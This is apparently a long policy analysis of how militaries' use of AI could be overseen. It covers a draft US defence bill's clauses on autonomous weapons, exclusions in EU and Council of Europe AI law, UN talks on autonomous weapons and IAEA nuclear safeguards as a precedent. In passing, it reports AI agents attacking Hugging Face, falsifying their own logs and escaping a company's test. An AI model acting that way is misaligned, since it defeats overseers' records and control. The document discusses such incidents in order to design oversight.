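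Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene in or stop its actions. The system would need fail-safes for manual control and would have to send its controllers adequate monitoring data. These requirements are sensible for a drone with a working radio link, but armies want autonomy partly because enemies jam radio links, and an operator can't take over a drone that no longer receives commands. The clauses could be read strictly, to exclude weapons meant to keep fighting after they lose contact, or loosely, to let the Pentagon build them as long as an operator could intervene while the link worked. Which reading applies matters more than the wording about responsibility.

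The system would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets. After a strike on the wrong building, investigators could see the sensor images, the version of the model, the score it gave the target and what appeared on the operator's screen. Engineers can store all of that, but the logic is harder to record because a neural network does not work through written rules, and an explanation the model produces afterwards may not match what drove its choice. Separate software should write the records and keep them out of the model's reach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked on falsifying their own logs.

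Another clause would require compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. American forces must already follow these, so the clause would mainly make designers consider them earlier.

The draft would require the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Congress created this office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services run most of the tests, while the office approves their plans and reports independently on the results. AI adds to the office's work because test results go out of date quickly. An enemy who learns how a system recognises tanks will disguise them, and a developer may replace the model within months. The Pentagon's budget request would nonetheless cut the office's funding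 by two-thirds, after Hegseth removed about half its staff in May 2025. Congress decides the final budget.

The draft would create an incident repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reports of near misses would probably be the most valuable, because other units might never hear of these incidents otherwise. If a drone locks on to an ambulance and its operator calls it off, for example, there is no wreckage and there are no victims. Civil aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since the 1970s, and pilots file them partly because they get some protection from penalties. Soldiers who expect punishment for reporting will report less, so an empty repository could mean either that the systems work well or that incidents are going unreported.

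The last major clause would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, and it matches stated American policy. The clause would not stop AI from interpreting radar data or recommending a response. The decision would still formally be the president's, even if the president had ten minutes to make it and relied entirely on an AI model for information about the attack.

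### The rival bills

Democrats introduced several other bills on military AI at about the same time. Elissa Slotkin, who later proposed the joint committee on AI safety, introduced one, as did Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the Senate licensing bill. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced hers on 2 June. Mark Kelly of Arizona worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on another, and the Armed Services Committee borrowed substantial parts of it.

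Gillibrand's bill would go further and also ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting. This would partly address the problem of the badly informed president. If software chose the targets on a menu of strikes, it would shape a nuclear attack well before anyone gave an order. The ban would have drawbacks, however, since planners use computers to avoid hitting more than they intend. A narrower rule might let AI calculate the effects of a strike while leaving people to choose the targets.

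On domestic surveillance, the committee's text differs most from the other Democratic senators' bills. Its protections are less specific than theirs, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft therefore deals much more fully with autonomous weapons than with surveillance, the other use that Anthropic refused. This is probably partly because surveillance law belongs mainly to the judiciary and intelligence committees, which makes a defence bill an awkward place to rewrite it. Until Congress updates that law, "all lawful uses" will include new kinds of surveillance that the old statutes don't cover.

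### The December compromise

The House passed its own version of the defence act on 22 July. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon after disputes over the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers. It finds the House friendlier to industry, while the Senate added many reporting requirements and restricted officials' travel until they met set objectives. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged negotiators to include strong limits in the final act.

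On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise, which still needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Several provisions on autonomy and testing appear in the procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026):

- Section 113 concerns standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones.
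- Section 212 concerns the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.
- Section 217 concerns a repository for tests and evaluations, along with regional test centres.
- Section 226 sets requirements for the autonomy of unmanned ships.
- Section 234 sets up a pilot programme on data security for AI systems.
- Section 241 calls for a plan and report on drone-centred army formations and autonomous capabilities.

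None of these is the framework that the committee approved in June. The repository in section 217 is for tests, so it does not replace a collection of failures and near misses in the field. The two titles have no heading for human judgment over the use of force, records of target selection or the nuclear ban. The negotiators may still have kept these rules, because Congress often places such rules in later titles. The 2026 act, for example, had its main AI provisions in the title on cyberspace. The surviving sections in the research title mostly help the Pentagon develop and test autonomous systems.

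### What Congress would learn

If the June framework became law in full, most of the new information would stay inside the Pentagon. Operators would get monitoring data, investigators would get targeting records, and safety staff would get the incident reports. Congress would depend on annual reports, briefings and whatever else its committees thought to request. Giving the defence committees the right to read the repository directly would take little effort and considerably improve Congress's access.

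The committees could question officials and commanders, in closed session where necessary. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Pentagon's inspector general could review particular programmes. People outside government would find it harder to challenge the Pentagon in court. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a case brought by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American whom the government reportedly meant to kill in Yemen, partly on the grounds that such decisions belonged to the elected branches. Anthropic was able to sue because it had lost business. A family abroad that lost relatives in a strike on a misidentified target would probably not get a hearing on whether the Pentagon had followed these rules.

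The department would still make the decisions. Its senior officials would approve weapons, its commanders would use them, and the testing office could criticise a system but not stop it. It is reasonable to leave individual strikes to commanders, since legislators cannot run a battle, but Congress could have a larger role before weapons are deployed. It could require a waiting period after notice of each new type of autonomous weapon, like the 30 days the atomic committee once had to examine proposals for sharing nuclear data.

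The consequences of breaking the rules would be uncertain. An officer who did so might face military discipline, but if the department kept poor records or waived too many reviews, any penalty would come mainly from Congress. Congress can withhold money, refuse to confirm nominees or, as the Senate bill did elsewhere, restrict officials' travel until they comply. Each of these sanctions needs a majority willing to confront the Pentagon, and none works quickly.

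Under the June framework, Congress could learn which autonomous weapons the Pentagon had approved, how they performed in tests and what kinds of failures units had reported. It would learn much less about software that recommends targets for a person to approve. If an officer approved eighty targets in an hour, a log could reveal that alarming pace, but a summary listing only eighty human approvals would look like full compliance. Members would have to ask for the times as well as the totals, and an international monitor would want the same records.

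Congress would also lack information about contract terms. Section 3252 requires the secretary to notify committees of an exclusion and explain it, but Hegseth's letters to them did not describe what milder measures he had considered before excluding Anthropic. The emails, the draft clauses and the four-page memo became public because the company sued and a judge published her findings. Suppliers that accept "all lawful uses" have no reason to sue, so committees that want to see the terms of those contracts will have to demand them.

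## International talks on military AI and the exclusions in AI law

Congress can at least demand the contracts under which American forces use AI, but no international body can demand anything similar from any government. The main international laws on AI exclude armed forces, and the declarations and talks that cover military AI have so far produced promises that nobody checks.

### What the AI laws leave out

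Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organisation, so it covers a contractor that analyses drone video for an army as well as the army itself. It also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

The scope of the military exemption depends largely on the word "exclusively". If a company sells image-recognition software only to an army, the Act doesn't apply. If it also sells the software to a police force, the product has to meet the Act's requirements, but the army's use stays exempt. An army can also buy a civilian system and convert it to military use without coming under the Act. The AI Office's powers over developers don't let it ask a European army how it uses a model.

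The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. It also calls public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This division is reasonable in principle, because the AI Office's staff are not specialists in the law of war and governments were unlikely to pass an Act that gave them access to weapons programmes. But it depends on international rules specific enough to govern such uses of AI, and in November 2026 governments were still arguing about whether those rules were needed.

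A government might also apply the national security label too broadly, for instance to a system that watches migrants at a border. In 2020, in cases about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A court could use that reasoning to decide whether the label is justified, but only if somebody found out about the system and sued.

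The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The organisation's 1949 founding statute put defence outside its remit in much the same words. Article 3 is less absolute on national security. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions. A government could therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies. If it didn't, it would still have formally accepted those conditions, but it could leave the agencies out of its reports to the other parties.

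The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the same organisation, applies an older treaty that has no blanket exclusion for defence. It has ruled on British detentions in Iraq and on the bulk interception of messages. Someone harmed by a European army's AI might therefore get a hearing there, but only after the harm was done and only if they knew AI was involved.

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, is similarly confined to the non-military domain. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel can study how agents escaped from a company's test, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face, but not what an army does with the same model. Its job is to assess existing research, and it has no right to inspect anything.

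The law of war still applies to all weapons, including those that use AI. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon. Each state carries out its own reviews and doesn't have to publish the results. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under Pentagon policy.

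### Declarations and summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, to test systems rigorously, to train the people who use them, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version omitted that passage. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not.

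The declaration has no legal force, and no office collects evidence of whether countries follow it. It may be most useful in domestic politics, where a member of parliament in an endorsing country could ask the defence minister which senior official approved a targeting system and what the tests found. The minister could plead secrecy, but could not easily call the question unreasonable, because the government has publicly promised both senior approval and testing.

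The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the more detailed Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

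Great-power rivalry probably explains part of that fall, but states also disagreed about the forum. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran regional consultations before the Spanish summit. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that many participating states preferred UN processes to initiatives outside the UN and wanted practical tools to replace general principles. The consultations included a simulation in which participants had to buy AI systems for an army, decide what assurances to demand from the supplier, and respond when something went wrong. That exercise may be more useful than another declaration to a small country that buys its military AI abroad.

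Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises both the Political Declaration and the REAIM documents for relying on abstract language about "responsibility". The group worries that governments will treat their existing obligations under the law of war as a matter of good practice. For example, the law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, whether or not they have pledged to act responsibly.

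### Software that recommends targets

Human Rights Watch wrote its paper for informal UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which the General Assembly had requested in resolution 80/58. They covered military AI in general, including software that proposes targets for a person to approve, which falls outside the UN's separate talks on autonomous weapons. The exchanges had no power to adopt rules.

Armies already use this kind of software in combat. According to Human Rights Watch, American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven system, combined with Claude, to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose munitions. The campaign in Iran began on 28 February, the day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. British forces tested a prototype called ASGARD during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, and its promoters said it cut the time between spotting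 and striking a target from hours or days to minutes.

The law requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. Human Rights Watch makes a good argument that an army that adopts a system for its speed should not be able to use time pressure as an excuse for skipping checks, because the army, unlike an officer under surprise attack, created that pressure itself.

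The group wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until governments have agreed safeguards. States that credit AI with the pace of their current campaigns are very unlikely to accept that. The group also wants immediate transparency about how armies use AI and how this affects civilians, which is a more realistic demand. Parliaments could use the information to question ministers, even if the UN did nothing with it.

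UNIDIR has since set up a permanent place for such discussions, the Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute established it in the summer with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. In October the centre announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The centre is also writing voluntary guidelines for the defence industry and studying how armed groups might misuse AI.

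The funding is encouraging because those five governments agree on little else about military AI. It also suggests that they don't expect the forum to cause them much trouble.

### The November review conference

UN talks on autonomous weapons have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2023, a group of government experts had the task to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

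The experts made some progress on definitions. Their working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A United Nations transcript shows that they adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* quotes campaigners' complaints that the United States, Russia and their allies had tried to weaken it. The parties then had to decide at their Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 November, whether to negotiate a treaty.

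Support for a legally binding instrument was broad. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. By the middle of the conference its count had reached 98, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, but even on that reading they would easily have won a vote.

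But the convention works by consensus, so in practice any party can block a decision. Obstruction had already been growing. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reports that the parties' previous annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. On the first morning of the review conference, Russia refused to adopt the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the dispute to observers' rights. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the EU speak. Delegates avoided the veto by talking informally, without the observers in the room.

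On substance, Russia objected that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and it wanted the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the US proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines about a month after the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

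Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side. They argued that the existing law was not designed for machines that make targeting decisions. Both sides are partly right. Existing law already forbids an army to attack civilians with any weapon, including an autonomous one. But it doesn't settle how long a drone may search for targets without supervision, or how much its operator must know about the area. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves much the same questions open by using the word "appropriate" instead of specific limits. The convention's history also counts against the Russian argument, because the parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 even though the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

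In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold describes how the proposal shrank over the week. Løvold writes for a newsletter that Lex International, a Geneva group in favour of a treaty, publishes, but the sequence of drafts is quite specific:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year.
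- By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Someone had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Hardly anyone knew what a framework protocol was.
- During the night, this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then the same thing without the presumption.
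- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia reportedly objected to both expressions that were removed at the end, and its delegates were said to lack instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries in favour of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. An opponent can easily exploit that fear when decisions require consensus. Russia was willing to leave without an agreement, so it had no reason to offer anything in return for each concession.

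### What "elaborate" commits states to

The decision gives the expert group two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under the law of war and report back in 2028. The group will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties have promised to continue this work but not to adopt its result, and the mandate doesn't specify what the instrument must prohibit. A single state could block the text in the expert group, or later when the parties decide on its legal form.

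The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" in a press release cited in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The step is small, but because the new mandate is for an instrument rather than elements of one, the parties should have a complete draft in 2028, and any state that blocks it will have to do so openly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026), which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them.

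A binding protocol would not by itself settle who checks compliance. The convention has no inspectors. Its protocol on mines relies on governments' annual reports on their own compliance and on consultations among the parties, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would probably do the same unless negotiators added something new. Governments would then tell one another that they had kept human control over their weapons, and nobody could inspect the records.

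Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Governments disappointed with the convention's rules on landmines did this in the 1990s, negotiating a separate, complete ban that they signed in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other countries did, and landmines became much harder to defend in public. The ban proved fragile in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia or Belarus, decided to withdraw. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same pressure from the start, since its members would be giving up a weapon that their most likely enemy was still building. But it would still let parliaments and courts in member countries hold their own forces to a definite rule.

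### Alerts, compacts and independent oversight

The United States and China may find it easier to exchange warnings than to accept limits. ABC News reports a proposal in September for the two countries to set up an alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security. The Soviet Union and the United States made a comparable agreement in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Such an agreement requires no inspection and reveals few secrets, and it could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

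The weakness of an alert system is that the sender decides what counts as an alert. A government also can't warn anyone about something it hasn't noticed, so no alert would have gone out until OpenAI understood what its agents were doing. If the United States and China build such a system, Congress should require the administration to send the relevant committees a copy of every alert, so that Beijing doesn't learn about failures of American AI before American legislators do.

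On 23 November, two days after the conference in Geneva ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that he asked member states to establish a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent and credible oversight, and called for action against autonomous weapons. He left open whether the overseers would have any authority over armed forces. The General Assembly excluded military matters from its scientific panel's remit, and it would probably be more reluctant to give a military remit to a body that could ask governments for evidence.

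Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed on 30 November that countries agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His government plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and Russia, but it decides by consensus.

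The proposal is in tension with Britain's reported resistance in Geneva nine days earlier to binding rules on weapons that act without human control. A possible defence is that Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, which is a different danger from a drone that picks its own targets. But "independent checks" would mean much more if they applied to the British army as well as to AI companies. MPs could ask Burnham about that before the negotiations begin.

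| Arrangement | Does it cover military use? | Is it binding? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Yes | Yes, for civilian uses |
| Council of Europe convention | Not defence; states may leave out national security | Yes, on states that ratify it | States report to one another, with the same exclusions |
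| UN scientific panel | No | No | It assesses research but cannot inspect |
| Political Declaration | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM documents | Yes | No | No |
| UN exchanges and UNIDIR forum | Yes | No | No |
| Conventional weapons mandate for 2027–28 | Only lethal autonomous weapons | Parties will decide after the drafting | No |
| Proposed US–China alert system | Threats to national security; military scope not settled | Not yet agreed | Each side would depend on the other's alerts |
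| Guterres's proposed framework | Not settled | Not settled | Independent oversight, not yet designed |
| Proposed Manchester Compact | Not settled | Not settled | Independent checks, not yet designed |

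## Nuclear safeguards and material in military use

Japan, South Korea and Turkey reportedly resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in November, yet all three have let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into their nuclear plants for decades. The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, look for signs that states without nuclear weapons are turning civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. These states may still use nuclear material for some military purposes, such as powering submarines. The rules for such uses are the closest precedent for an international monitor that deals with armed forces but is not allowed to learn their secrets.

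### How the agency checks a state

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The standard safeguards agreement dates from the early 1970s and is known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

The checks begin with the state's own accounts. Each government runs a national system that divides its nuclear plants into zones, called material balance areas, and reports what enters and leaves each one. Inspectors then test the reports by counting containers, weighing some of them, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras help to reveal whether anyone has moved material between visits. For each zone the agency works out a simple sum:

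material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 519 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. It might be stuck in the pipes, or the scales might be slightly off, so the agency compares the gap with the normal measurement error. At large plants, the error alone can exceed 8 kg of plutonium, the agency's yardstick for a possible first bomb. A plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kg, which is why cameras and seals matter most at such plants.

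The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to one of its reports on Iran (IAEA, 2025). According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals.

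The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may not pass on what it learns to other governments or the public, except that it may give its Board of Governors certain details the Board needs. A state can refuse to send copies of sensitive designs to Vienna and have inspectors read them on its own premises. It can also reject individual inspectors, although the Board can take up repeated refusals. These confidentiality rules bind the agency, but nothing in the standard safeguards agreement stops a government from giving its own parliament everything it gave the inspectors. A minister therefore could not validly cite the agreement as a reason to withhold that information from parliament.

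The 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The Board can demand urgent action and report the state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot impose fines or force entry into buildings.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on material that states had declared. They regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The accounts of declared material were accurate but did not reveal it. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

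The agency's main remedy was the Additional Protocol, a second agreement introduced in 1997. A state that joins must also report on uranium mines, fuel research, the manufacture of sensitive equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can go to any building on a nuclear site, often with a day's notice, and to some places with no nuclear material. They can wipe surfaces to check for invisible traces of uranium. The host can insist on managed access, which limits what inspectors see, but must still give them a way to answer their question.

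By the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements had the protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The protocol lets the agency try to judge whether a state has undeclared material, as well as whether the declared material is still there. The EU (2026) told the Board in June that the agency had reached this broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

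The protocol is optional, and governments disagree about whether it should be. The EU treats it as part of the current standard. Brazil (2026), which has not joined, told the treaty's review conference in May that additional protocols are "voluntary, sovereign instruments". Brazil is right about the law, but Iraq's record strongly supports the EU's position.

### Inspectors who check other inspectors

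Much of Europe accounts for its civil nuclear material through a regional system, Euratom. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 requires the European Commission to ensure that this material is not diverted from its declared use (European Commission, 2025). Plant operators report to the Commission, and its inspectors visit them. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet* explains that Euratom was the central accounting system for all of Britain's civil plants under safeguards before Britain left. Britain then had to build a domestic replacement.

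Euratom can sanction companies that break its rules, a power the IAEA lacks. In 1990 the European Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for several months for breaking them. The company challenged the decision at the EU's Court of Justice and lost. But Euratom's remit excludes material that a member state is processing for military needs or has placed in a military establishment.

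At first, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors work or joined them in mixed teams, rather than simply accepting Euratom's findings. Chitumbo, then a section head at the IAEA, wrote with colleagues that this took more effort than anyone wanted and caused needless duplication. In 1992 the two organisations agreed to share equipment, plan inspections together and stop sending two inspectors where one was enough. Each still had to be able to reach its own conclusions. About 60 per cent of Euratom's inspections are now joint.

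Argentina and Brazil had both run secret enrichment programmes under military governments, and each worried about the other. In 1991 they set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. An agreement among the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA lets the IAEA carry out checks as well. IAEA records show that the agreement has been in force since March 1994. In December 2025, six ABACC inspectors and six IAEA inspectors trained together on Brazil's enrichment plants.

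Neighbours have good reasons to watch each other closely, but they might overlook a problem to protect good relations. The IAEA's separate measurements guard against that. The arrangement has not prevented every dispute about secrecy. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, and the IAEA spent months negotiating what its inspectors could see. The IAEA settled for a better view of the pipes and valves around the machines, which let inspectors follow the uranium without studying the centrifuge design.

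Brazil also has a domestic check. Its 1988 constitution allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes and with the approval of its Congress. A Brazilian president who wanted a bomb would have to deceive legislators, Argentine inspectors and the IAEA, each with different sources of information.

### What paragraph 14 requires

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered warships, whose reactors use the same kinds of material. Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, which covers this gap, a state that wants to put safeguarded material to a permitted military use must first tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about the activity. The state must make clear that it has not promised, for example to the supplier, to keep the material in peaceful use, and it must promise not to make nuclear explosives from the material while normal safeguards do not apply.

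The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful activity, for instance when a navy sends used fuel to a civilian store.

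The agency's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting. Under paragraph 14, it must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". An inspector could therefore know how much uranium a navy had and how enriched it was, without learning the reactor's design or the submarine's location. The agency has no say in whether the state should have submarines, which remains a question for that state's government and voters.

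This division makes sense for a secret activity, but it leaves a long gap in the checks. The US Navy designed its Virginia-class submarines to run for about 33 years on their first load of fuel. If a state removed some of that fuel after ten years, ordinary inspections might not reveal it for another two decades. Measuring the fuel before and after would help, but a reactor consumes uranium as it runs, so the amount consumed would partly reveal how heavily the submarine had been used. The agency and the navy would have to agree on a measurement precise enough to detect a theft without disclosing details of the submarine's patrols.

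No state has completed such an arrangement, although the provision is more than fifty years old. Canada planned to acquire nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the plan before it needed an arrangement.

### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

Australia is likely to test paragraph 14. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, it will buy American submarines and later build its own around complete, welded reactor units from abroad. The reactors use weapons-grade uranium. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. It would need to cut open a reactor unit and chemically treat the fuel to make a weapon.

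The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Australia describes a good deal of checking well before any fuel arrives. Australia supplied early designs for the new facilities. Inspectors visited a naval base and the planned construction site, took environmental samples and studied satellite images. Negotiators were discussing how inspectors could verify the fuel before it entered the arrangement, how long the arrangement would last and when ordinary safeguards would return. In *Agenda item 11*, Fox (2026) told the Board in June on behalf of the three AUKUS governments that the talks were continuing.

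Brazil's case falls under Article 13 of its four-party agreement with Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA, which explicitly covers naval propulsion and refers to "special procedures". Brazil intends to make its own fuel from low-enriched uranium and is building a prototype reactor on land. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Brazil says the agency has proposed technical ways to protect classified information about the fuel. In September 2024, inspectors tested a procedure for checking the prototype's construction without exposing sensitive parts. Japan's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025) noted that the technical talks had accelerated. They were still continuing in May 2026, when Brazil described them to the treaty's review conference.

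The two programmes carry different risks. Australia would hold weapons-grade uranium but has no plants for extracting it from the fuel. Brazil's submarine fuel would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, but Brazil has enrichment plants, and without the Additional Protocol the IAEA knows less about any undeclared plants or material Brazil might have. A standard text for every navy would probably suit one of the two programmes badly, as Brazil argues. But if each arrangement is entirely separate, the next state can pick the most convenient terms from the earlier ones.

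South Korea has also formally asked to begin talks under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, the Korea Times reported in September 2026 (*IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*). The United States approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines in November 2025, but nobody has settled who will supply the fuel.

China objected at the Board on 18 November, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). Its ambassador said the Board and all member states, not only technical negotiators, should decide how the agency monitors the fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. Britain had made the same case in September, in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026).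 Britain also defended states' right to talk to the agency in confidence and said Australia's arrangement would come to the Board for "appropriate action".

China has an interest in delaying its rivals' submarines, and letting every member state negotiate the text would give it a way to do that. The procedural complaint still has some merit, because "appropriate action" might mean either a vote to approve the arrangement or merely taking note of it, and the first arrangement will influence all the later ones. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, wrote for InDepthNews that the AUKUS governments at first claimed the authority to set the standard themselves and gave way only under sustained criticism. The Board could vote on the reporting rules and the dates without seeing classified drawings, because paragraph 14 keeps them out of the arrangement.

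Publication would also help legislators. The agency marked its 2024 reports on Australia and Brazil for official use only, then released both five days later. Brazil says it requested the release of the reports on its programme. Legislators in both countries could then read what the agency had told foreign diplomats and ask their defence ministries about what the reports left out.

### The American exclusion

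The five recognised nuclear powers have no treaty duty to accept safeguards. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed this imbalance in 1967, according to the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The United States responded by offering to accept safeguards at its own nuclear facilities, except those with direct national security significance. It signed an agreement to do so in November 1977, two months after Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

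The American government decides what the exclusion covers. It gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the agency may choose some to inspect. The agency usually chooses few, because the United States already has thousands of warheads and checking for secret production of more would reveal little. The offer has mostly served to reassure other countries that inspections do not burden only their industries.

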